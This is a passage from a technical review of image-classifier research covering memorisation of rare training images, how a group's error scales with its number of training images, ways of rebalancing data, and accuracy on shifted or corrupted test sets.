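On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images included mislabelled ones and outliers as well as rare but ordinary ones, so the useful images probably contributed more to accuracy than this average suggests.

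For the main test, Feldman and Zhang looked for strong pairs, in which a training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in a strong pair | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Of these, images with only one strong training partner | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

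Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image each, as the theory predicts. MNIST has few such pairs of test and training images because its images vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which are at most 2% of the dataset. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Based on the exponent that D'Amico and colleagues measured for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, removing a random 2% would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, as accuracy on them fell from 72% to 45%. The removed images had helped the networks classify almost nothing except the few test images that resembled them, which is strong evidence for the theory.

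In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang took a ResNet-50 trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on each subset. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. So the memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which had already placed the odd images near others of their class.

### How far the scores can be trusted

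Some of the strongest pairs result from how people collected the photographs. Training images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or came from the same series of photos. CIFAR-100 has many of these, so part of its 8.88% comes from duplicates rather than rare kinds. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar but separate photographs.

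Noise affects which pairs near the threshold get selected. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set was also in the other.

The method also misses kinds that are only slightly less rare. If one example is enough to learn a kind, removing an image matters only for networks whose 70% subset contains no other example of that kind. With two training images of a kind, this happens 30% of the time, so each has an influence of 0.3. With three, the influence is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.15. The 2.92% of ImageNet test images therefore includes only those that depend on the very rarest kinds, and is likely a lower limit on how much the long tail matters.

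Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that the memorisation score measures generalisation, or how unusual an image is, more than memorisation. Networks get nearly all their training images right, so an image's score is almost the same as the chance that a network gets it wrong when trained without it. Two near-identical odd images would both get low scores even if the network had memorised both.

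This is a fair criticism of the 32% figure. The figure means only that, for about a third of ImageNet's training images, networks that had not trained on the image misclassified it at least 30% of the time, which is one point on the consistency profiles described earlier. The removal experiments and the strong pairs hold up better because they measure how training images affect the classification of other images.

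Becker and colleagues' own measure gives each training image a random label and adds an extra output layer that tries to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. Success requires retaining something specific to individual images. On CIFAR-100, the layer's accuracy on an image's random label had a correlation of only 0.08 with the image's memorisation score. Both measures are called memorisation, but they clearly measure different things.

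### Combining rare parts

The lookup table needs an example of each rare kind, but some rare kinds are combinations of more common parts. Suppose one airplane photograph in 100 shows a seaplane and, independently, one in 100 is taken at night. Then one in 10,000 shows a seaplane at night. About 90% of training sets with 1,000 airplane photographs would have no such picture, but a typical set would have about ten seaplanes and ten night shots. A network that can combine what it learned from these might classify a seaplane at night correctly.

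Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the frequency of the features falls as a power law. The model recovered most of the rare features in its training data, including many that appeared only once, and did well on new combinations of them. Their upper bound on its ordinary test loss shrinks with the exponent −β/(1+β), apart from a logarithmic factor. The lookup table has the same exponent, because neither can learn features that never appear in training. If the training values are noisy, the model's estimate of a feature with a single example has an error about as large as the noise.

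Zhou and colleagues also tried this with ResNet-18 networks. Each input was three MNIST digits, and the network had to predict their sum. Low digits were common and high ones rare. Across 32,000 training inputs, 0 appeared 77,435 times and 8 only 955 times. They varied the number of 9s in training and tested on inputs with at least one 9, most of them in combinations that never occurred in training. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well, but a network that received the three digits as the red, green and blue channels of one image did much worse.

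To test memorisation directly, they added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, to the training data. Each character appeared once and had its own value from 0 to 9. Each test input paired two of these characters. The table shows the test loss with and without strong weight decay, which discourages memorising.

| Network | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
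| Digits processed separately, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Digits processed separately, one combining layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Digits processed separately, two combining layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All digits processed together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that could combine parts did far better when they were free to memorise. Their average training loss was low in both columns, but the training set contained only ten of the rare characters, so the average is weak evidence of whether the networks had learned them.

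The test inputs reused the same ten pictures, so the experiment shows that networks can recombine memorised images, but not that they can recognise a new picture of a rare kind. Photographs also don't come with their parts in separate channels, so a standard image classifier may be closer to the network that failed. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can also make it harder for a network to combine features, for example when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

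### What happens when networks can't memorise

If the long-tail theory is right, stopping a network from memorising should hurt it most on rare cases. Becker and colleagues tested this by turning their measure into a penalty. Whenever the extra layer predicted the random labels, training adjusted the rest of the network to make them harder to predict.

The penalty's effect depended on the amount of data. On the full ImageNet, it raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the test accuracy of a Wide ResNet while training accuracy stayed the same. A transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also got worse, so the dataset mattered more than the type of network. When Becker and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if they kept a large part of the data. Networks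 memorise more on small datasets, so if memorisation were simply bad, the penalty should have helped most there.

They then used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others but the test set is unchanged. With a strong penalty, the transformer did not learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty sometimes helped, but not always.

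This fits the theory's prediction about rare cases, but 80 images is far more than one. A class with 50 training images does not consist only of singletons, so the penalty probably removed more than memorisation of unique images. It also moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers instead of eliminating it. Duplicates also affected the CIFAR-100 result, as the penalty did less damage when Becker and colleagues used a version of the test set without copies of training images.

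Differentially private training, which Carlini and colleagues used to score images, limits memorisation by capping how far any one image can move the weights in each step and by adding noise. Feldman cites 2017 results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, examined which images models classify less accurately when trained with differential privacy. They trained LeNet on MNIST and another small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with and without privacy. They ranked test images by how much each added to the spread of its class, as a proxy for atypicality. Without privacy, accuracy was nearly the same for the most and least atypical images, but with privacy it was markedly lower for the most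 atypical ones.

They also derived this pattern for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model, an image consists of a class signal and a noisy part that differs between classes, and networks can classify images with a weak signal by memorising the noisy part. Private training disrupts this memorisation more than it disrupts learning the signal. However, the argument compares upper limits on the two errors, and a higher upper limit does not prove a higher error.

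The experiment is hard to compare with the earlier ones because ordinary networks had no trouble with the images that Zhang and colleagues counted as atypical. Those were therefore not the images at the bottom of the consistency ranking, which networks still get wrong after training on most of the dataset. The two groups could overlap if ordinary networks got the atypical images right only by memorising similar ones, as the theory says. But a network that is worse overall will usually lose more accuracy on difficult images than on easy ones, whatever made it worse, so the wider gap under private training doesn't by itself show that lost memorisation is the cause.

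## How does error on a rare class or group depend on its number of training images?

Researchers can vary the number of training images for a named group, such as a class or an age band, and measure how the group's error changes, but most kinds of image in the long tail have no name.

A classifier can do much worse than chance on a rare class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small convolutional network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, with 400 images each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks. It classified 13 of 150 test trucks correctly, where random guessing would get about 37, and labelled 103 of them automobiles. Accuracy also differed between classes with the same number of training images. The network recognised 134 of 150 automobiles but only 60 of 150 cats, mostly because it mistook cats for dogs.

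### A formula for one group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error as the sum of three terms:

error ≈ σ²n_g^−p + τ²n^−q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training images from the group, and n is the size of the whole training set. Adding images from any group shrinks the second term, but only images from the group itself shrink the first. The constant δ (delta) is the asymptotic error, like α in the extended power law. σ² and τ² scale the first two terms, and p and q are exponents, written here as positive numbers. The formula applies only above a minimum group size, so it leaves out the flat start of the curve.

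If each group has its own separately trained classifier, images of other groups can't help, and τ is 0. If the groups make no difference to the task, only the total number of images matters, and σ is 0. Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case, a linear model in which two groups share the same weights but each has its own constant offset. Only a group's own examples help estimate its offset, so the error from that estimate is proportional to 1/n_g. Every example helps estimate the shared weights, so their error shrinks as 1/n.

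They fitted the formula to two image tasks, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. In the first task, the network classified birds, planes, horses and cars from CIFAR-10 by whether they move by air or by land. The groups were animals and vehicles. Each group is half air and half land, so changing the mix of groups doesn't change the balance of labels. In the second task, the network classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and the groups were patients aged 55 or over and patients under 55. Error on this task is 1 − AUROC, the chance that the network gives a random benign lesion a higher malignancy score than a random malignant one.

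| Task | Group | σ² | p | τ² | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air or land | animals | 3.61 | 0.47 | about 0 | – |
| Air or land | vehicles | 2.56 | 0.54 | about 0 | – |
| Skin lesions | 55 or over | 0.37 | 0.20 | about 0 | – |
| Skin lesions | under 55 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

On the CIFAR task, each group's error depended almost entirely on its own training images, and both exponents are close to the classical 0.5. Training on vehicle images barely reduced the error on animals, probably because learning to tell a plane from a car doesn't help much in telling a bird from a horse. The earlier training may also have reduced the benefit, since a network that can already detect edges and textures has less to gain from other groups' images than one that starts from random weights.

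The skin-lesion curves are much flatter. With p = 0.20, halving the error on older patients would take 32 times as many images of them. Images of older patients did reduce the error on younger patients. The fitted formula gives an error on younger patients of 0.056 with 2,000 training images from each age group, 0.053 after adding 2,000 more images of older patients, and 0.050 after adding 2,000 of younger patients instead.

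The formula assumes that extra images never hurt, whatever group they come from. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in the same skin-lesion archive, which combines images from several medical studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of its lesions are benign, and many of its photographs show colourful patches that make them easy to identify. Leaving SONIC out of training raised AUROC on the other studies' test images from 0.890 to 0.905. A likely reason is that the network could use the patches to recognise benign lesions, which doesn't help on images without them.

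### Animals and vehicles, worked through

Suppose 10% of the training images in the CIFAR task show animals. The fitted formula gives these errors:

| Training images | Animals | Vehicles | Animal error | Vehicle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 14.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the data multiplies animal error by about 0.72 and vehicle error by about 0.70. The gap between them narrows from about 17 percentage points to 12, but animal error stays about seven times as high as vehicle error. More data in the same proportions would not reduce this ratio.

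Rarity accounts for only part of that factor of seven. With 5,000 training images of each group, the formula gives an error of 6.7% for animals and 2.7% for vehicles, a ratio of about 2.5.

The fitted parameters are much less certain than these figures suggest. For animals, the estimate of τ is nearly zero, but its standard deviation is 1.8 million, so the fit could not determine the second term. Rolf and colleagues found that the estimates also changed with the minimum group size and the choice of subsets, and they warn against reading much into individual values. The CIFAR fit used only groups of at least 500 images, so the first row of the table is at the edge of the fitted range, and the fit isn't a reliable way to predict the error with 50 animal images.

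### Rare species of bird

Classes are harder to treat this way than groups, because a network that sees few trucks also learns that "truck" is seldom the right answer. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Van Horn and Perona, 2017) probably has the most thorough measurements of how error depends on class size. It used bird photographs from eBird, a site where birdwatchers record sightings, and a large Inception network already trained on ImageNet. For each species, the training and test pictures came from different photographers, which avoids most near-duplicates.

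They first gave every species the same number of images. These are the test errors:

| Images per species | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.4% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 26.0% | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 12.7% | – |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | – | – |

Van Horn and Perona summarise this by saying that error at least doubles with every tenfold cut in images. That holds for every step except the one from 100 images to 10 with only ten species, where error rose by a factor of 1.7. Doubling per tenfold cut corresponds to an exponent of −0.30, almost the same as the one Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The curve is steeper where there are more images, with an exponent of about −0.45 between 1,000 and 10,000. Error at 100 images per species is nearly the same with 10 species as with 1,000, so the number of images per class seems to matter far more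 than the number of classes, at least once each class has about 100 images.

Next, they kept 990 species at 10 images each and increased the other ten from 10 to 10,000 images each. The common species reached 94.7% accuracy. Accuracy on the rare species went from 33.2% to 34.8%, although the training set had grown elevenfold. With 100 images per rare species, accuracy on those species stayed at about 71% when images of the common ones were added.

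Van Horn and Perona's supplementary results suggest that some knowledge transfers from common species to rare ones, although they conclude that almost none does. When they raised the number of training images for each of 100 common species from 10 to 1,000, accuracy on the 900 rare species rose only from 34.0% to 38.6%. When they scored the same networks on the same photographs but excluded the common species as possible answers, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.9%. The extra images had taught the network something useful about birds in general, but most of the benefit disappeared in the first test because the network kept mistaking rare species for common ones.

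An uneven collection therefore gives a higher average error than an even one of the same size. The largest long-tailed dataset in the study had 550,692 images of more than 2,000 species and gave an average error of 48.6%. Using a curve like the one in the table, Van Horn and Perona estimate that the same number of images spread evenly across species would give about 27%. They also estimate that birdwatchers would need 100 years to supply 10,000 photographs of each of the 2,000 most photographed species.

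### Choosing how many images of each group to collect

Someone with a budget for 10,000 images can use fitted formulas to decide how to divide it. If all groups have the same exponent p, Rolf and colleagues show that overall error is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

(s_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

where s_g is the group's share of the test images. If two groups are equally hard and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the test images should make up about 19% of the training images. A rare group's curve is still steep, so each extra image of it removes more error, and this partly makes up for its small share.

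The CIFAR fits have different exponents, so the best mix has to come from trying out values in the formula:

| Animals among 10,000 training images | Animal error | Vehicle error | Overall error, if 10% of test images are animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 28% | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 86% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Overall error is lowest when about 28% of the training images are animals, but it barely changes between 10% and 50%. Animal error falls by more than half over that range. Copying the natural proportions would leave the rare group with much higher error without lowering overall error. Making the two errors equal takes 86% animals and greatly reduces accuracy on vehicles. Rolf and colleagues measured the same general shape directly, with overall error climbing sharply below 10% animals and above 80%.

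Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similar plateau with four groups, such as water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds. For each dataset, they trained a network on each of 343 mixes of the groups and compared the average of the four group accuracies. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one and some beat it, although the best of 343 measurements will overstate that mix's true accuracy. They also derived a rule for which group to add images to next, based on how easily the network can tell the groups and labels apart. The rule raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance, but they tested it from three starting mixes chosen because their theory predicted a large advantage there.

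In practice, the formula has to be fitted to a pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this process with book reviews, because they needed a large dataset. They drew 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, trained models on subsets of different sizes and mixes, and fitted a curve for each genre. They then collected new data in the proportions with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. Averaged over ten trials, this gave lower error on that genre than sampling the genres equally or in their natural proportions, and overall error was no higher.

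The recommended share of history reviews varied widely across the ten trials. It ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new dataset was the size of the pilot, and from 0.002% to 82% when the new dataset was eight times as large. The best share in hindsight for the larger dataset was about 7%. A pilot of a few thousand examples can probably show which group needs more data, but not exactly how much more. Rolf and colleagues add that collecting data from a particular group can mean surveilling them more or pressuring them to consent.

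### Making rare images count for more

When researchers can't collect more images of a rare group, they usually make more use of the ones they have. *Reweighting* makes mistakes on those images count more in training, and *oversampling* shows them to the network more often. *Subsampling* instead removes images of the common groups until all groups are the same size.

Oversampling repeats a rare class's images without adding new ones, so the 90 trucks in *Introduction to Computer Vision* would still be only 90 different trucks. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) makes this point about reweighting and resampling in general, since both rely on the same finite set of rare images. In the bird experiments, choosing species equally often in each batch, which repeats the rare ones, gave 32.1% accuracy on rare species in one dataset and 33.5%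 in another, compared with 34.2% and 38.6% for ordinary random batches. On 30 tabular datasets, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found that oversampling improved accuracy on the rare class, but mostly by giving up accuracy on the common class.

Another problem with reweighting is that its effect can wear off during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested class weights on CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, with one class weighted as low as 1/256. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Early in training, the share of images the network classified as dogs followed the weights, but after many epochs the weights made no difference.

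This happens because a large network eventually classifies every training image correctly. Further training then mostly moves the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest images on each side. The boundary's final position depends on where those images are, which loss weights don't change. Strong weight decay or early stopping can keep the network from reaching this point. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) finds that re-weighting has a strong effect on rare classes early in training.

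Subsampling maintains accuracy on the worst group better than reweighting does. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), worst-group accuracy sometimes fell over long training with reweighting but stayed stable with subsampling. On photographs of celebrities, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports a worst-group error of 15.1% for a large network with subsampling and 25.6% for a small network with reweighting. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The networks differ in size as well as method, but the paper also shows that making the network larger increased worst-group error under reweighting and reduced it under subsampling.

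This result does not fit the formula of Rolf and colleagues. Subsampling reduces n but leaves the rare group's n_g unchanged, so the formula predicts that the group's error will stay the same or rise. If removing common images lowers that error, those images must have been raising it, for example because the network learned a shortcut from them that fails on the rare group, and the formula has no term for this effect.

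Rolf and colleagues also compared training methods on their own image tasks. The method that worked best for individual groups was *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains the network to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. This method and oversampling helped most when a group was almost absent from the training set. Their advantage shrank as the group proportions improved, so much of their value seems to come from compensating for a badly proportioned dataset.

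### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Accuracy on some groups doesn't depend on how many of their images are in the training set. Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025) by keeping the size of the training set fixed and raising one group's share of it from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They used chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and MNIST. The table shows how much accuracy on a group rose as its share went from 0% to 100%. Each figure is the slope of a fitted straight line, averaged over the two groups in each split, for networks trained further on the new mix.

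| Dataset | How they split the images | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | patient's age | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | patient's sex | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | source of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | patient's sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | patient's age | 4.9 |

On X-rays, a network trained only on men was about as accurate on women as one trained only on women. Low initial accuracy on a group, a small share of the original training data, and imbalanced labels did not consistently predict which groups would gain.

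Alloula and colleagues attribute the differences to how far apart the groups are in a network's internal representations. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis have nearly the same representations, the final layer can't classify them differently, and training images from either group are equally useful for both. They measured this separation by the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the two groups' representations have identical distributions and 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. They proved that, if the network's earlier layers stay fixed, changing the mix of groups in the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most twice this distance, plus any change in overall accuracy.

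A two-layer convolutional network was trained to classify red and green MNIST digits as odd or even. Changing the share of red digits in training had little effect on accuracy for either colour, even when one colour was rare. In contrast, accuracy on the digits 0 to 4 fell sharply when those digits were rare, and the same was true of 5 to 9, because learning that 7 is odd doesn't help the network classify 2. The distance between low and high digits was about twice the distance between the colours.

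The same pattern held on the larger datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch. The correlation between distance and benefit ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the datasets and ways of measuring distance. To try to show that separation causes the benefit, they added a penalty that pushed the groups' representations together. With the penalty, the average gain from a larger share fell from an already small 1.0 point to zero, but overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%.

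A group that gains nothing from a larger share of the training images has a σ close to zero in the formula, so the power law has almost no trend to fit. When Alloula and colleagues fitted it to women's X-rays, the estimate of τ was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. Straight-line fits were more stable, but they can hide a threshold. The slopes were on average about twice as steep over the first and last 10 percentage points of a group's share, so a group may need some images of its own even when a larger share adds little.

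## Does more data close the gap on shifted or corrupted images?

More data from the same source adds few or no shifted images, so any improvement on them has to come from what the network learns from ordinary ones. For many kinds of shift, accuracy on shifted images can be predicted from accuracy on ordinary ones, because the two rise together along a fixed curve. More training data moves a network along this curve but not above it.

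### Building a shifted test set

The mildest shifts arise when researchers collect new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they can, as they did for CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2. Networks still do worse on the new images than on the original ones, although people do about equally well on both.

CINIC-10 has a larger shift. It uses CIFAR-10's ten labels, but its pictures come from ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10's own test images degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather or digital effects such as JPEG compression. It has 15 standard types of corruption, each at five strengths.

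### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large convolutional networks. For each classifier, they plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary images. For most shifts, the points formed a narrow band well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal.

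The band is straightest on a *probit* scale. The probit of an accuracy is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Raw accuracy can't go above 100%, which would force any straight line to stop. The probit has no upper limit, and it stretches the differences near 100%. On this scale the relationship is

probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(ordinary accuracy) + b

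where a is the slope and b the intercept. These are the fits for some of the shifts:

| Training images | Shifted test images | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | the same regions, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

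For the satellite photographs, shifted accuracy is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst, so even a worst-group score can follow a line.

The drop on re-collected images comes partly from training on the original source and partly from the new images being harder for networks. Miller and colleagues took networks trained only on ImageNet and tested them, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, neither of which shares a source with their training data. The accuracy gap between the two test sets was smaller than for CIFAR-trained networks, but the ImageNet-trained networks still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2.

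Miller and colleagues also give a simple model that produces a line. Each of its two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift scales the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit of shifted accuracy is almost exactly α/γ times the probit of ordinary accuracy. The random movement hardly matters because, in thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always at right angles to the one the classifier uses. The model explains why very different classifiers can share a slope, but it doesn't explain a nonzero intercept, because its line always passes through 50% on both axes.

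### What the line does to a learning curve

Take an invented line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4. An ordinary accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.27, which is an accuracy of about 61%. Other accuracies convert in the same way:

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Shifted error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 18 points | 1.4 |
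| 80% | 61% | 19 points | 2.0 |
| 90% | 73% | 17 points | 2.7 |
| 95% | 82% | 13 points | 3.6 |
| 99% | 93% | 6 points | 7.2 |

As accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the gap in percentage points shrinks to a third of its size, but the ratio of the error rates more than triples. As with typical and atypical images, whether more data closes the gap depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

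The line also makes the learning curve for shifted images shallower. Suppose error on ordinary test images follows a power law with an exponent of −0.5, so that 16 times as many training images cut it from 20% to 5%. Shifted error then falls from 39% to 18%, an average exponent of only −0.28. Halving ordinary error from 20% takes 4 times as many training images, while halving shifted error from 39% takes about 12 times as many. If ordinary error levels off at 5%, shifted error levels off at 18%.

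### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, described earlier, compares a classifier's shifted accuracy with this line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the shifted accuracy that the line gives for standard classifiers. They fitted the line on a logit scale, which has nearly the same shape as the probit. With the invented line, a classifier that gets 80% on ordinary images and 65% on shifted ones has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A classifier that gets 95% and 82% has none, although it is much more accurate on both kinds of image.

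A method can raise effective robustness by making a classifier worse on ordinary images, so Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change the method causes in accuracy on shifted images. In one test, they scored each network on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that on average they were less accurate on this test than standard networks.

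### Changing only the number of training images

Miller and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% of the training set (500 images) to 80% (40,000), and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both test sets, and the points stayed on the line fitted to other classifiers, with an R² of 0.99. The same held for CINIC-10, fog-corrupted images and the satellite photographs. Changing the training time or other training settings also moved classifiers along the line.

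This result is useful for anyone who can do only a few training runs. In principle, one could fit the line with low-compute networks trained on small subsets, measure the full ordinary learning curve, and convert it into a curve for shifted images. Even with an R² of 0.99 across a wide range of accuracies, though, an individual network can miss the line by a point or two, so small differences between networks would need a direct test on shifted images.

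Taori and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They cut ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million images by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, down to about 40,000 images. Accuracy fell with each cut, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. They also trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested them all on the same 125. The number of classes affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

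All these subsets are random samples of the same source, and Taori and colleagues note that this may not reflect how real datasets grow. Much larger collections from other sources gave some networks extra robustness, though the gains on ImageNetV2 were small and uneven. Extra data might also start to help only once ordinary accuracy is near its maximum, which experiments on subsets of ImageNet cannot test.

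### Corrupted images at five training set sizes

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, trained ResNet-34 networks on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, in steps of 10,000, and tested them on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy rose with the number of training images. They ran this test only with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise its error. More data also raises accuracy on uncorrupted images, so the result alone does not show that the gap closed.

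Yi and colleagues proved an upper limit on error for shifted images that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. The limit is useful only when the shift changes pixels slightly. They say it can't be applied to sets such as ImageNet-R, which swaps photographs for cartoons and other renditions.

How they trained the network made a large difference even with the full 50,000 images. The table shows accuracy at the strongest corruption level:

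| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Brightness | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 57.8% | 71.0% |

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary images, so the 13-point difference on corrupted ones is a difference in effective robustness. Changing the amount of data in the subset experiments produced no comparable difference. Despite its better average on corrupted images, the adversarially trained network did about 16 points worse on fog and 17 points worse on contrast, so someone picking a classifier for foggy roads by the average would get the wrong one.

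### A few images per class

When training sets are very small, people usually start from a network already trained on other images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) adapted such networks using 1, 5 or about 13 labelled images per ImageNet class. In the standard setup, they kept the network fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. They averaged accuracy over five shifted test sets, including sketches, other renditions and ImageNetV2.

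A single line fits the results of standard networks well, whether they were trained on the small subsets or the full dataset. This holds for both ImageNet (R² of 0.94, with an average error of 1.75 points) and iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (R² of 0.96). This extends the earlier results to far fewer images per class, though these networks were pretrained rather than trained from scratch.

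Methods for improving robustness carried over less well between dataset sizes. One of them, LP-FT, trains the last layer first and then the whole network. Camelyon is a set of tissue images that tests whether a classifier still detects tumours in slides from a new hospital. With all 302,436 training images, LP-FT raised accuracy on the new hospital's slides by 7.5 or 11.3 points, depending on the starting network. With 15,000 images, it gave no improvement from either starting network. A robustness result from a full dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform with a few thousand images.

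### Shifts that do not follow a line

Camelyon is also the clearest natural exception to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. In such a case, a learning curve on ordinary slides gives very little information about error at the new hospital.

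Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, and Miller and colleagues found part of the reason. Their model gives a line only if the shift does not change the shape of the clouds. Ordinary Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, whereas real images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier that relies on the directions with little variation should lose much more accuracy than one that doesn't, even if they are equally accurate on clean images. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same directions as CIFAR-10 images do, the R² of the line rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

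Choosing test images by one network's mistakes also bends the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on atypical images. ImageNet-A contains web images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A learning curve on this test set would stay flat and then rise suddenly, at a point that depends mostly on which network was used to pick the images.

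### A test set on which better networks do worse

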